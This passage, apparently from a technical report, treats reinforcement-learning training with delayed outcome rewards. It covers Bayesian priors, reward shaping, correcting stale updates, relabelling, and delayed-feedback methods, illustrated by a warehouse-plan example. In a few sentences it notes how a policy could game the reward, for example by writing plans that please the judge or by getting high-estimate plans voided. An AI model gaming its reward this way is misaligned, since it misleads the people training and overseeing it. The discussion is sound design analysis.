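The value of *k* depends on how much success rates differ between plans with the same prior. In the Beta model, the variance of these rates is *m*(1 − *m*) / (*k* + 1). With *k* = 6 and a prior of 0.55, the standard deviation is 0.19, so many plans have true rates between about 0.35 and 0.75. Luck accounts for 6/7 of the variance in a single outcome and differences between the plans for only 1/7, which is why the rubric keeps a weight of 6/7 after one result.

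The trainer cannot estimate *k* from plans that companies carry out only once, because about 55% of them will succeed whether every plan has a 55% chance or half of them have a 90% chance and the other half 20%. The trainer needs many plans with at least two results each. If companies run 100 plans with this prior at two warehouses each, about 34 will succeed at both if *k* = 6, compared with 30 if all the plans are equally good. Chance alone can easily produce a gap of four.

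A trainer will often have to choose *k* largely by judgement, and the choice has a large effect at first. After one success, the estimate is 0.70 with *k* = 2 and 0.57 with *k* = 20. Testing several values is sensible, especially if the choice between them would change the sign of an advantage. *k* should be smaller when the prior is based on few past plans.

The formula assumes that the results are independent once the plan's success rate is given, but eighteen warehouses that share a carrier will tend to succeed or fail together. If their results have a correlation of 0.2 for reasons unrelated to the plan, they provide only as much evidence as about four independent results, and the rubric's weight should be 0.59 instead of 0.25. Milestones do not count towards *n*, because they are indirect evidence about one final result and the odds calculation already gives them their proper weight.

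### Payoffs that settle in parts

The same model can handle a payoff that arrives in instalments. Suppose a plan has four equal parts, such as a savings target for each quarter of a year, and each part is worth 0.25 if the company meets the target. Under the result target, settled parts count at their actual value and the updated success rate applies only to the rest:

reward = value already earned + share still unsettled × updated rate

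Two parts of the plan have settled and one of them succeeded, which contributes 0.25 to the reward. Half the payoff is still open and the updated rate is 0.54, so the reward is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.54 = 0.52.

The trainer double counts if it adds the banked 0.25 to the full 0.54. The sum of 0.79 is too high because it credits the plan for its past success and also includes an estimate for the two parts that have already settled. After two successes, the same mistake would produce a reward of 1.16, more than the plan could ever earn.

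Reusing an updated estimate as if it were the original prior causes a less obvious error. Suppose the first two parts succeed, so the rate rises from 0.55 to 0.66, and then a third succeeds. Starting from the original prior and counting all three results gives a rate of 0.70. Starting from 0.66 with *k* = 6 and counting all three gives 0.78, because the first two successes are counted twice. The trainer can avoid this by recalculating each time from the day 0 prior and the full list of results, which the ledger's dated rows make easy.

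The table describes a plan that meets every target except the second. Its last column shows how much of the reward still comes from the original prior.

| Latest result | Already earned | Updated rate | Reward | Weight of the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| First part: success | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Second part: failure | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Third part: success | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
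| Fourth part: success | 0.75 | – | 0.75 | 0 |

The prior's weight falls faster than *k* / (*k* + *n*) because each result both improves the estimate of the success rate and reduces the share of the payoff that is still uncertain. Once all the results are in, nothing is left to estimate and the rubric has no weight. A trainer who wanted to reward the decision would instead use the estimated success rate, which is 0.63 after four results, with the rubric keeping a weight of 0.60.

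Using one rate for all the parts assumes they are equally difficult. The first savings are often the easiest to find. When they are, the trainer should estimate a separate rate for each quarter from past plans, because otherwise an easy first success will raise the reward too much.

### How much noisy outcomes can teach

The case for keeping the rubric is strongest if training on single outcomes works badly. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tested this by training three versions of a small model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, on school mathematics problems whose answers lie between 25 and 75. The first version was rewarded for coming close to the true answer. For the second, Levy treated the answer as a percentage chance and randomly replaced it with 100 or 0, so an answer of 60 became 100 in 60% of cases and 0 in the rest. The third was rewarded only for using the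 right format.

The share of problems for which the model gave the original answer was:

- 0.75 with true answers
- about 0.65 with coin flips
- 0.675 with format alone

The coin-flip figure of 0.65 is an average over several runs, with a standard deviation of 0.025. Levy concludes that the noise usually did harm. But 0.65 is only one standard deviation below 0.675, so it is safer to conclude that the model learned nothing useful from 512 coin flips. The gap between 0.65 and 0.75 is about four standard deviations, which is much harder to attribute to variation between runs.

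In a note added in October 2026, Levy says that the version of GRPO used in the thesis weakens the thesis's results on outcome training. The problem is the division by the group's standard deviation. Suppose an event has a 90% chance and the model's forecasts are all close to 0.9. When the event happens, higher forecasts earn slightly more than lower ones, and when it doesn't, they earn much less. These effects should cancel out, but dividing by the standard deviation gives the small differences as much weight as the large ones. Since the event happens nine times out of ten, training pushes the forecasts towards 1. Part of the failure may therefore come from the algorithm and not from the noise.

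Levy then trained models on real questions, using current prices from the prediction market Polymarket instead of outcomes as targets. A price of 60 cents corresponds roughly to a 60% chance. The training used the 512 most-traded questions, each with a short summary of relevant news. On a log-based score of agreement with the market, where higher is better, the 1.5B model rose from −1.66 to −0.42. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, scored −0.62 with the same summaries. The 3B and 7B models ended at −0.31 and −0.41, so size made little difference.

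The models learned to match the market, but these scores don't show that they predicted events better. When Levy used the outcomes of past questions as the target instead, the models ended up answering 50% to everything. In that setup they also had to look up information on Wikipedia themselves, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the target. Still, together with the coin-flip experiment, it suggests that a small model learns much faster from a good probability than from a single result. The warehouse has no market price, but its milestone estimates of 0.71 and 0.50 could serve the same purpose if the rates behind them are sound.

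### Training without any outcomes

DeepForecaster, Chai and colleagues' agent, goes further and never uses outcomes as rewards. While researching a question, it periodically condenses its findings into notes and clears the rest of its working context, which divides each run into segments. A judge scores every segment on its searches, handling of evidence, reasoning, probabilities and the accuracy of its notes, using only what the agent could see at the time. The reward is the average score, from 0 to 1, or −1 for a serious violation such as an invented fact.

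Chai and colleagues tested it on questions that resolved after training. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25.

| Forecaster | ForecastBench (229 questions) | Polymarket-Sim (126 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.198 | 0.221 |
| After learning from example runs with notes | 0.192 | 0.162 |
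| After rubric training with GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| After rubric training with PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| Market prices | – | 0.134 |

The PPO version beat several much larger models, including GPT-5.5, but not the market. On Polymarket-Sim, most of the improvement came before rubric training, and with so few questions the remaining 0.015 could be chance. The gain on ForecastBench is more convincing. The results also depended on how the trainer applied the rubric. With one score for the whole run and no notes, PPO barely changed the ForecastBench result and made the model less accurate on Polymarket-Sim.

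#### The variance theorem

Chai and colleagues also prove that a rubric can, under one condition, give a better training signal than the outcome. Let *R* be the final reward, and let *V*ₖ be the reward expected just before segment *k*. The policy's update for that segment is a direction *z*ₖ, which would make the segment's actions more likely, multiplied by a measure of how well the segment went. There are two ways to measure that:

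update from the outcome = *z*ₖ × (*R* − *V*ₖ)

update from an ideal rubric = *z*ₖ × (*V*ₖ₊₁ − *V*ₖ)

The outcome version includes everything that happens after the segment, even luck, while the ideal rubric includes only the change in expected reward during the segment. By definition, *V*ₖ₊₁ is the average of *R* given everything known at the end of the segment, so the two updates are equal on average. The rubric version's variance is lower by the average of |*z*ₖ|² × (variance of *R* that remains after the segment). This benefit grows as the outcome comes later and involves more luck.

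The condition is that the rubric is calibrated, meaning its score equals the change in expected reward. DeepForecaster's actual rubric instead measures the quality of the work. A careful search that turns up nothing new would get about 0 from the ideal rubric, but could get close to 1 from the judge. The proof still holds with some error, as long as the error is smaller than the reduction in noise, measured in standard deviations. That limit applies to a single segment, and a consistent error will not average out over thousands of them. Measuring the error would require outcomes.

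#### Outcome training works too

Training on outcomes also improves forecasters, including Han and colleagues' three models and Ye and colleagues' AlphaBet. Chai and colleagues did not compare DeepForecaster with a version trained on outcomes, so their results don't show which reward would have worked better for the same agent.

The number of outcomes probably explains part of the contrast with Levy's results. Every day, FutureWorld selected almost as many questions as the 512 coin flips Levy's model was given in total. A warehouse trainer with 100 completed plans has an amount of data much closer to Levy's, and each outcome is weak evidence about the plan that produced it. Together, the outcomes give the average success rate to within about 0.05, so at first they are more useful for calibrating the prior than for judging individual plans.

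## Correcting updates already made on the provisional reward

When the month-three result lowers the warehouse plan's reward from 0.71 to 0.50, the updates based on 0.71 are already in the policy's weights. The trainer cannot cleanly remove them, because every later update started from the weights they produced. The simplest correction is one more update on the same plan, scaled by the change in reward, though the trainer could instead replay whole trajectories with their new rewards.

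### One more update on the old action

Suppose a policy chooses between two plans, each with a 50% chance. A single number controls the choice: the logit, which is the logarithm of the odds of choosing the first plan and starts at 0. If the policy picks the first plan, the policy-gradient update is:

change in logit = step size × advantage × (1 − current chance of the plan)

With a step size of 1 and a provisional advantage of +0.3, the logit rises by 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and the plan's chance rises to 53.7%. Then the trainer learns that the reward was 0.5 too high, so the advantage should have been −0.2. The correction uses the same formula with the revision in place of the advantage, multiplied by the importance ratio:

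correction = step size × revision × ratio × (1 − current chance of the plan)

The ratio is 0.537 / 0.5 = 1.07, so the correction is −0.5 × 1.07 × 0.463 = −0.249. Many methods cap the ratio at 1, which shrinks the correction to −0.231.

| Training | Logit | Chance of choosing the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional advantage only | 0.150 | 53.7% |
| Corrected, full ratio | −0.099 | 47.5% |
| Corrected, ratio clipped at 1 | −0.081 | 48.0% |
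| Right advantage from the start | −0.100 | 47.5% |

Both corrections remove most of the error, but the clipped one falls about 8% short of the change needed. The clip has no effect when the signs are reversed, so that the provisional advantage is −0.3 and the reward later rises by 0.5. The plan has then become less likely, so its ratio is below 1, and the correction brings the logit to 0.099 with or without the clip. Clipping at 1 therefore weakens the correction for plans that training wrongly encouraged, but not for plans that it wrongly discouraged. This is a drawback for a trainer who worries about plans that merely please the judge, because those are plans that training wrongly encourages.

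PPO's usual clipping rule, by contrast, stops an update only when the policy has already moved far enough in the direction the advantage indicates, so it would not limit a correction lowering the probability of a plan that earlier updates had encouraged.

The example also assumes a fixed baseline. Under GRPO, the correction for each attempt should be its new advantage minus its old one, because revising one reward changes every advantage in the group. When the warehouse plan's reward rises from its prior of 0.55 to 1, its advantage rises only from 1.63 to 1.73, because it was already the best of the four and the group's standard deviation also grows. The second attempt's advantage falls from 0 to −0.44, although nobody has learned anything new about that attempt.

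#### Why methods clip the ratio

A real plan has many tokens, and its ratio is the product of the ratios for those tokens. If each of 1,000 tokens has become just 1% more likely, the product is about 21,000, so one such plan would outweigh everything else in the update.

*IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) addresses this problem in a system where many copies of an agent play games while a central learner updates the policy. The copies lag several updates behind the learner, so it always trains on actions chosen by a slightly older policy. The paper's correction, V-trace, gives each action its own ratio and truncates it at a chosen limit. This controls the noise, but the agent's value estimates then settle on those of a policy between the old one and the current one. If the old policy chose between two actions equally and the current one chooses the first 80% of the time, a limit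 of 1 produces the values of a policy that chooses it 71% of the time.

The rewards of the later steps also depend on the old policy. A warehouse plan might contain a sound diagnosis followed by a bad choice of supplier that the current policy would no longer make. If the plan fails, a corrective update penalizes the diagnosis for the choice of supplier. *COPC* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls this advantage staleness and shows that adjusting the ratio alone cannot remove it. Errors in the ratio and the advantage also interact, because the update multiplies the two. Suppose the right ratio is 1.2 and the right advantage is −0.2, but the trainer uses 1 and −0.1. The product should be −0.24 but is −0.10, an error of 0.14. The wrong ratio contributes 0.04 and the wrong advantage 0.12, while their interaction reduces the error by 0.02. In other cases the interaction makes the error larger,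 so *COPC* recommends tuning the two corrections together.

COPC corrects both, and it beat the strongest competing method for training on old data by 2.03 points on mathematics with tools and by 2.77 points on search tasks. Most competing methods collapsed late in training on the search tasks, while COPC stayed stable. Its gains persisted when the data was 64 updates old. These results are encouraging for corrections to old language-model outputs, but the rewards in these experiments did not change after they were assigned. Six months of regular training would also involve far more than 64 updates.

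### Paying revisions as differences

The warehouse plan's reward changes three times, and each change can have its own corrective update. The trainer first trains on the prior and then pays only the difference between each new estimate and the last one:

| Time | Estimate | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 0.55 | +0.55 |
| Month 1 | 0.71 | +0.16 |
| Month 3 | 0.50 | −0.21 |
| Month 6 | 1 | +0.50 |

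The rewards add up to 1, the final outcome. Each intermediate estimate appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the total doesn't depend on how good the estimates were. If the plan had failed, the last reward would have been −0.50 and the total 0.

Adding a bonus for each milestone has no such guarantee. Suppose one kind of plan succeeds 50% of the time and always meets two early milestones, while another succeeds 60% of the time and meets neither. With a bonus of 0.1 per milestone on top of the outcome, the first kind receives an average reward of 0.70 and the second 0.60, so training favours the worse plan. If the trainer uses differences as rewards instead, the averages are 0.50 and 0.60.

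#### The link to potential-based shaping

This is a case of a well-known result about reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide an agent towards a distant goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged if they have this form:

extra reward = *γ* × potential of the new state − potential of the old state

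The potential can be any function that gives each state a number. The discount on later rewards is *γ*, which is 1 here because the ledger applies no discount. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any other kind of extra reward can make a worse policy look best.

For the warehouse, the potential is the current estimate of success. Ng and colleagues assumed a fixed potential, but a trainer who refits the prior or the milestone rates changes the estimates during training. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended the proof to potentials that change over time. When they add up the extra rewards along any sequence of states, the intermediate potentials cancel and leave:

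shaped total = original total − potential of the first state

The first potential is the same whatever the agent does next, so it cannot change which action is best. This holds even if the potential never converges, as Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated with potentials that kept changing at random.

The proof has three practical consequences for the ledger.

The first state must be the task before the agent has written anything. Its potential can be 0, which makes the day 0 reward 0.55 − 0. If a trainer used only the later revisions, the plan's total reward would be 1 − 0.55 = 0.45. The reward would then measure how far a plan's outcome exceeds its rubric score, and the policy could raise it by writing plans that the judge underrates.

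Each correction must subtract the estimate the trainer used, not a recalculated one. Suppose the trainer used a prior of 0.55 for the plan, refitting lowers that prior to 0.42 before month one, and meeting the first milestone then raises the estimate to 0.59. The right correction is 0.59 − 0.55 = +0.04. Subtracting the refitted prior would give +0.17, making the total 0.13 too high. The old rows in the ledger prevent this mistake because they keep the original estimate.

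The potential must also return to zero at the end. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) cites this as the only requirement on the potential when a task has a finite length. In the table, the final reward is the outcome of 1 minus the last estimate of 0.50. A void plan breaks this rule because it keeps its last estimate permanently. That does no harm on average if the estimate was sound and the warehouse closed for reasons unrelated to the plan. If the policy can influence which plans become void, it can gain by having them voided while their estimates are high.

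### Why the sum is only approximate

The provisional reward and its correction add up exactly, but their effects on the policy do not, because each is multiplied by an update direction that depends on the policy at the time. In the two-action example, the direction was 0.5 for the first update and 0.463 for the correction. The full ratio nearly compensated for this difference because the policy had barely changed.

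Suppose that months of training on other plans had raised the chance of the first plan to 88% before the revision arrived. The correction needed to cancel the original mistake is still −0.250, but the full-ratio correction is only −0.105 and the clipped one −0.060. Averaged over the actions the old policy might have taken, the full-ratio correction gives the right direction for improving the current policy in light of the revision. But it cannot undo the old update or its consequences, such as which plans the policy went on to write. The optimiser adds a further error. Han and colleagues, for example, used AdamW, which scales each step by the size of recent gradients, so a revision of −0.5 won't necessarily move the weights five times as far as one of −0.1.

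When a prediction is a weighted sum of fixed features, an algorithm can correct earlier updates exactly without redoing them. *True Online Temporal-Difference Learning* (van Seijen, Mahmood and colleagues, 2015) starts from a procedure that returns to the initial weights whenever new data arrives and redoes every earlier update with the latest targets. Ordinary temporal-difference learning matches this procedure only approximately, and only when the steps are small. The paper's algorithm matches it exactly with almost no extra computation, and in the paper's tests it learned at least as fast as the ordinary version in every domain. A language model's output is not a weighted sum of fixed features, so correcting its earlier updates exactly would mean repeating months of training.

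Advertisers face a related problem when a click that a model has already learned as "no purchase" leads to a purchase after all. Ding, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Influence Functions*, estimate what retraining with the right labels would have produced:

change in weights ≈ (1/*n*) × *H*⁻¹ × (sum of gradients with old labels − sum of gradients with new labels)

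Here *n* is the number of training examples, both sums cover the examples whose labels changed, and *H* is the Hessian, which measures how sharply the loss curves around the current weights. Dividing by the curvature scales the change according to how strongly the rest of the data constrain the weights. If the model is the average of 1,000 labels and one label changes from 0 to 1, the formula raises the average by 0.001, exactly the same as recalculating it. An ordinary corrective step moves the average by an amount that depends on the step size.

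Inverting *H* is impractical for a large model, so Ding and colleagues find the change with the same kind of step-by-step optimisation used to train it. Their method predicted purchases better than existing ones on two public datasets. But it assumes that the model has reached the minimum of a fixed loss. A policy in the middle of reinforcement learning has not reached a minimum, and its training data changes as the policy changes. For the warehouse agent, the plain corrective step is easier to justify, as long as the trainer treats it as an approximation.

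### Retroactive Advantage Correction

Raj's Retroactive Advantage Correction is the most direct published attempt to build these ideas into language-model training. It works as follows:

1. The trainer updates the policy on the fast reward and puts the example in a queue.
2. When the slow reward arrives Δ updates later, the trainer subtracts the fast reward from it.
3. The trainer multiplies this difference by a weight for its age and by the clipped importance ratio.
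4. The result joins the advantage in the next update.

In symbols:

correction = *α* × exp(−Δ/1000) × min(1, current probability / old probability) × (slow reward − fast reward)

new advantage = advantage + correction

The gain *α* is normally 1. The exponential is the age kernel, which gives older corrections less weight. It has little effect at the delays Raj has in mind, since a reward that arrives 25 updates late keeps 97.5% of its weight. But at ten updates a day, a trainer would make 1,800 updates in six months, and the warehouse's final revision would keep only 17% of its weight. The trainer would need to give the kernel a much longer time scale or drop it.

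#### The bias theorem

Raj proves how much of the gap between fast and slow rewards the method corrects on average:

expected total correction = (1 − *η*) × expected total of (slow reward − fast reward)

The quantity 1 − *η* is the average of *α* × age weight over all possible delays, with a reward that never arrives counting as zero. If every reward arrives and *α* × age weight is 1, then *η* is 0 and the corrections close the whole gap. If every reward arrives after 25 updates and *α* is 1, they close 97.5% of it. With a single fixed delay, setting *α* to 1 divided by the age weight closes the remaining gap.

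The theorem requires that, for a given state and action, the clipped ratio averages one and is independent of the difference between the slow and fast rewards.

Espeholt and colleagues do not assume the condition on the average, although Raj describes it as standard for V-trace. Their theorem requires only that the truncated ratio have an average above zero, and they note in the proof that the average is at most one. With a clip at 1, the average falls below one as soon as the policy changes, because at least one action becomes less likely, which puts its ratio below 1, and no clipped ratio can exceed 1 to offset it.

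In the earlier example, the policy moves from 50% and 50% to 80% and 20%. The unclipped ratios are 1.6 and 0.4, which average one under the old policy. Clipping lowers the 1.6 to 1 and the average to 0.7. The shortfall of 0.3 is the total variation distance between the two policies, or the probability that has moved from one action to the other. Raj's appendix gives the same formula, so the exact result applies only if the policy has not changed. Removing the clip restores the average of one across actions, but the theorem requires it for each action separately.

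#### Naive training, waiting and correction

Raj compared the method with two obvious alternatives on the three-state toy problem, which is small enough that the best policy can be calculated exactly. The fast reward was the true reward plus random noise, and two slow channels supplied the true reward after an average of 25 updates. The error is the distance between the learned policy and the best one.

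| Method | Time | Error | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive: ignore late rewards | 1× | 0.045 | 1× | – |
| Wait for late rewards | 26× | 0.0017 | 27.1× | 20.3–98.7 |
| Retroactive correction | 1× | 0.0009 | 47.9× | 20.9–151.3 |

The correction greatly reduced the error, but it is much less clear that it was more accurate than waiting, because the two ranges overlap almost completely. Without the age kernel, the correction reduced the error by a factor of 27.1, the same as waiting did, and the theorem gives no reason why shrinking the corrections should help. The safest conclusion is that, on this problem, correcting late was about as accurate as waiting and took 1/26 of the time.

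More importantly, Raj held the ratio at 1 in this comparison, which means the policy had not changed since it acted. The test therefore leaves out policy drift, the main obstacle to correcting a six-month-old plan. Removing the clip also made no difference because the ratio was fixed at 1.

The benefit also depends on the problem. The reduction averaged 17.9× over five randomly generated versions of the three-state problem, but fell to 4.65× with 20 states and eight actions. The pattern of delays mattered less. With a faster-decaying age kernel and an average delay of about 20 updates, the reduction stayed between 9.3× and 9.5× across five patterns, some with occasional very long waits.

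#### Which action receives the correction

The correction formula uses the old action's reward and ratio, but the result goes into the advantage of the next update, which belongs to a new action. For the warehouse, the disappointing month-three result would count against whichever plan the agent wrote in April.

In the two-action example, the policy has a logit of 0.15 when the revision of −0.5 arrives. If it picks the first plan again, adding −0.5 to that plan's advantage lowers the logit by 0.231, as it should. If it picks the other plan, the same −0.5 makes that plan less likely and raises the logit by 0.269. The policy picks the first plan with probability 53.7% and the other with probability 46.3%, so the two effects cancel exactly in expectation. Because the revision doesn't depend on the new action, it acts like a baseline, adding noise without correcting the earlier update on average.

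The bias theorem does not reveal this problem because it adds up the corrections regardless of which actions they change. V-trace avoids the problem by multiplying its correction by the update direction of the action the agent took. In Raj's small test problem, the same few states and actions recur constantly, so the corrections may have reached the right entries, but two long-range plans are almost never identical. A trainer who adopts the method should therefore keep the queue and the formula but apply the correction to the old plan's stored tokens, as in the first example of this section.

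In Raj's checks with larger models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 500 prompts, a 7-billion-parameter model with an untrained scoring layer supplied the fast reward, and a trained reward model supplied the slow one. When each slow reward arrived, Raj added the difference between it and the fast reward to the advantage of whichever prompt was current. With a fixed delay of five steps, this reduced the error in the advantages by a factor of 1.38. With two kinds of variable delay, the factors were 0.96 and 1.02, so the correction had almost no effect.

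Results were better on another measure, the cosine similarity between the advantages and their ideal values, where 1 means the same direction. It rose from −0.22 to between 0.58 and 0.73. This may only show that the late differences corrected an overall gap in level between the two scorers, which subtracting the group mean would remove anyway. The fast reward was also far worse than most rubrics, since its correlation with the slow reward was −0.53.

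Two further checks at this scale confirmed the theorem's arithmetic to machine precision. For instance, with no delay and a frozen policy, adding the difference (slow reward minus fast reward) to the fast reward gives the slow reward. None of these checks involved training a policy.

### When some outcomes never arrive

An early mistake can be corrected even if the outcome arrives late, but not if it never arrives. In FutureWorld, about 36% of the questions had no answer when Han and colleagues' system checked. If the same share of warehouse outcomes never arrived, 1 − *η* would be 0.64, and the corrections would close only 64% of the gap between the provisional rewards and the truth.

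Suppose 100 plans each have a prior of 0.55, but only 40 would succeed. The correct revisions add up to 40 − 55 = −15. If 36 outcomes go missing at random, the trainer sees about 25.6 successes among the remaining 64 plans, and the revisions add up to 25.6 − 35.2 = −9.6. The average reward across all 100 plans then falls from 0.55 to 0.454 instead of 0.40. Dividing each revision by 0.64, the fraction of outcomes observed, brings the total to −15 and the average to 0.40.

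This scaling works only if the missing plans would have needed the same average revision as the plans whose outcomes arrived. If all 36 missing plans are failures, the 64 outcomes that arrived include 40 successes. Their revisions add up to +4.8, which becomes +7.5 after dividing by 0.64. The average reward rises to 0.625 although only 40% of the plans succeed, so the scaling makes the error worse.

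| Missing outcomes | Average reward, unscaled | Average reward, divided by 0.64 | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 at random | 0.454 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 36 failures | 0.598 | 0.625 | 0.40 |

If the chance of a missing outcome depends on something in the ledger, the trainer can scale each group separately. Suppose 90% of outcomes arrive for short plans and 45% for long ones. Dividing the short group by 0.90 and the long group by 0.45 corrects the average as long as outcomes go missing at random within each group. If failure itself makes outcomes disappear, the trainer needs data on the plans with missing outcomes. One option is to find the outcomes for a random quarter of those plans and count each one four times. In the example, nine failures counted four times contribute 36 × −0.55 = −19.8, and adding the +4.8 from the other plans gives the correct total of −15.

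The trainer should divide each correction by the share of outcomes that will eventually arrive, not the share that has arrived so far. If only 10% of a batch has resolved, dividing by 0.10 would scale up the corrections from those few plans to cover the whole batch, and later arrivals would then correct the same gap again.

Scaling also makes individual rewards less accurate. When the revision is divided by 0.64, a success moves a plan from 0.55 to 1.25 and a failure moves it to −0.31, while a plan with no outcome stays at 0.55. These errors cancel over many plans, but in a group of four a single scaled reward can dominate the comparison. With few outcomes, it would be better for the trainer to use the weights when refitting the prior and leave the individual revisions unscaled.

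## Relabelling stored trajectories and training on them again

The trainer can also correct earlier training by replacing the reward on a stored trajectory and training on the whole trajectory again. When the warehouse plan misses its month-three target, its reward falls from 0.71 to 0.50. Relabelling trains on the full 0.50, whereas a corrective update uses only the change, −0.21. Relabelling changes the reward only on the training copy, and the ledger keeps its dated rows.

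### The procedure

1. Select the trajectories that the news affects. A milestone result affects the plan that produced it and, under GRPO, the other attempts in its group. A refitted prior affects every unresolved plan.
2. Recompute each reward from the plan's prior and its full list of results, using the same version of the prior and milestone rates for the whole batch.
3. Recompute the baseline.
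4. Apply importance ratios, using the token probabilities from the day the agent wrote the plan. Probabilities from a later replay would hide part of the policy's drift.
5. Leave out trajectories that exceed an age limit, measured in policy updates.
6. Adjust for any earlier training on the same plan, so that it doesn't count twice.

The third step is easy to overlook. The table shows the warehouse group before and after the month-three result.

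| Attempt | Old reward | Old advantage | New reward | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen plan | 0.71 | +1.71 | 0.50 | +1.51 |
| Second | 0.45 | −0.31 | 0.45 | +0.30 |
| Third | 0.40 | −0.70 | 0.40 | −0.90 |
| Fourth | 0.40 | −0.70 | 0.40 | −0.90 |

If the trainer changed the chosen plan's reward but kept the old mean of 0.49 and standard deviation of 0.13, the plan's advantage would be +0.08 instead of +1.51. Under PPO, the trainer should recompute the baseline by running the current critic on the stored trajectory.

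FutureWorld's replay doesn't need the last step because it trains on each forecast only once, after the outcome is known. A trainer who has already used a provisional reward has to deal with the update it produced.

### PEBBLE relabels everything it has stored

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) updated its reward model repeatedly during training, and each time used the new model to recompute the reward for every step in the agent's memory. Its agents learned to control simulated robots from a teacher's preferences. The teacher picked the better of two short clips of behaviour, a reward model learned from these choices, and the agent learned to maximise the model's score. Each new round of choices changed the reward model, which left the stored rewards out of date. Earlier preference-based systems mostly avoided this problem by training only on recent experience, but they needed far more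 data.

Lee and colleagues measured the effect of relabelling on a single task, training a simulated four-legged robot to walk using 1,400 choices from a scripted teacher and averaging over ten runs. Relabelling alone improved performance considerably, and adding an initial phase in which the robot explored without a teacher improved it further. Across three movement tasks, the full method with 1,400 choices performed as well as the same learning algorithm with direct access to the true reward.

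The result doesn't transfer directly to GRPO, because PEBBLE uses a different kind of algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic. Its critic learns to predict the value of each stored action, whichever policy chose it, so it needs no importance ratios. Training on relabelled rewards also replaces what the critic learned from the old ones. If the critic has learned a value of 0.71 and the stored reward changes to 0.50, further training moves its prediction towards 0.50. In policy-gradient training, each replay adds another update to the weights without removing the earlier ones.

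*Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the stored rewards but changes how often the agent trains on each experience. Its method, DEER, detects changes in the environment by comparing recent rewards with slightly older ones, then favours old experience whose estimated value has changed little. On a simulated running robot, after a large change in friction and joint damping, DEER earned an average reward of 9,856, compared with 8,044 for the best alternative. Without a change, the methods performed about equally well.

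The trainer should relabel the old reward if a warehouse's results are corrected in the ledger, because that reward was wrong. If the company has since moved to a new building, the old reward may be right but no longer relevant, so the trainer should give the plan less weight.

### How adding a corrected label distorts the data

Online advertisers have worked on delayed labels for longer than language model developers have. The delay model in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) is hard to use with continuous training because it would need regular snapshots of the data showing which clicks had led to a purchase by each date.

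*Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (Ktena, Myana and colleagues, 2019) studied a simpler system at Twitter, which predicted whether a user would click on a video ad. A click could come anywhere from a minute to a day after the user saw the ad. Waiting for accurate labels would have delayed updates to the model, and even a five-minute delay could do considerable damage. The system therefore labelled every ad as a failure as soon as a user saw it. If the user later clicked, the system added a second copy labelled as a success, but the original failure label had already influenced the model.

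The same approach would distort a warehouse trainer's data. Suppose 40 of 100 plans eventually succeed. The trainer first enters 100 failures and later adds 40 successes, which makes the success rate look like 40/140, or 28.6%. In general, a true rate of *p* appears as:

apparent rate = *p* / (1 + *p*)

Even if every plan succeeded, the apparent rate would be only 50%.

| How the trainer enters late results | Failure rows | Success rows | Apparent rate |
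|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces the old row | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| Adds a row for each success | 100 | 40 | 28.6% |
| Adds a row for every plan | 160 | 40 | 20% |

Replacing the row fixes the stored data but cannot undo the old example's effect on a model already trained on it. Ktena and colleagues therefore tested three ways to correct for the extra failures.

The first is calibration, which lets the model learn the distorted rate *b* and then converts it to the true rate with *b* / (1 − *b*). In the example, 0.286 / 0.714 gives the correct 0.40. The second weights each success by 1 + *p* and each failure by (1 − *p*)(1 + *p*). With *p* = 0.4, the 40 successes count as 56 and the 100 failures as 84, which again gives 40%. Nobody knows *p* in advance, so the model uses its current prediction in its place. Ktena and colleagues proved that the resulting updates still move the prediction in the right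 direction.

When a success arrives, the third method also takes a training step to cancel the old failure. This is the closest to correcting an earlier policy update, and it proved unstable. If *f* is the model's predicted chance of success, training on an ordinary success pushes the log-odds up with a strength of 1 − *f*, which fades as the prediction approaches 1. Cancelling the old failure adds *f*, so the total is always 1 and the push never fades, however high the prediction is.

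In offline tests of a deep network, the three corrections performed almost equally well. They differed in a week-long live test, where each version handled 1% of traffic. Weighting raised revenue per thousand ad requests by 55% compared with leaving the labels uncorrected, and calibration raised it by 54%. The third correction, stepping back from old failures, had raised revenue by 37% when the model diverged after two days. A warehouse trainer should therefore test corrective updates in a continuing run, because a good result on a fixed dataset may not hold there.

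### Counting every case the same number of times

Gu, Sheng and colleagues (2021), in *Real Negatives Matter*, identified another distortion. Adding a row for each success over-represents the types of plan that succeed more often. Suppose the ledger holds 100 plans for small warehouses, of which 60 succeed, and 100 for large ones, of which 20 succeed. The added rows bring the totals to 160 and 120, so small warehouses make up 57% of the data instead of half. Ktena and colleagues' weights correct the success rate within each type but not this imbalance.

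Gu and colleagues' method, DEFER, adds a second row for every case once its result is known, including cases that stay failures, so each type of case keeps its proper share of the data. The success rate in the data is still wrong, as the last row of the table above shows, so DEFER also reweights the examples. It waits 15 minutes before labelling a click, so it labels the quickest purchases correctly the first time.

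The table shows results on the Criteo purchase data. Ranking accuracy is the chance that the model rates a random buyer above a random non-buyer. Log loss measures the error in the predicted probabilities, and lower is better.

| Training on new data | Ranking accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8075 | 0.5425 |
| Late purchases never added | 0.7989 | 0.6149 |
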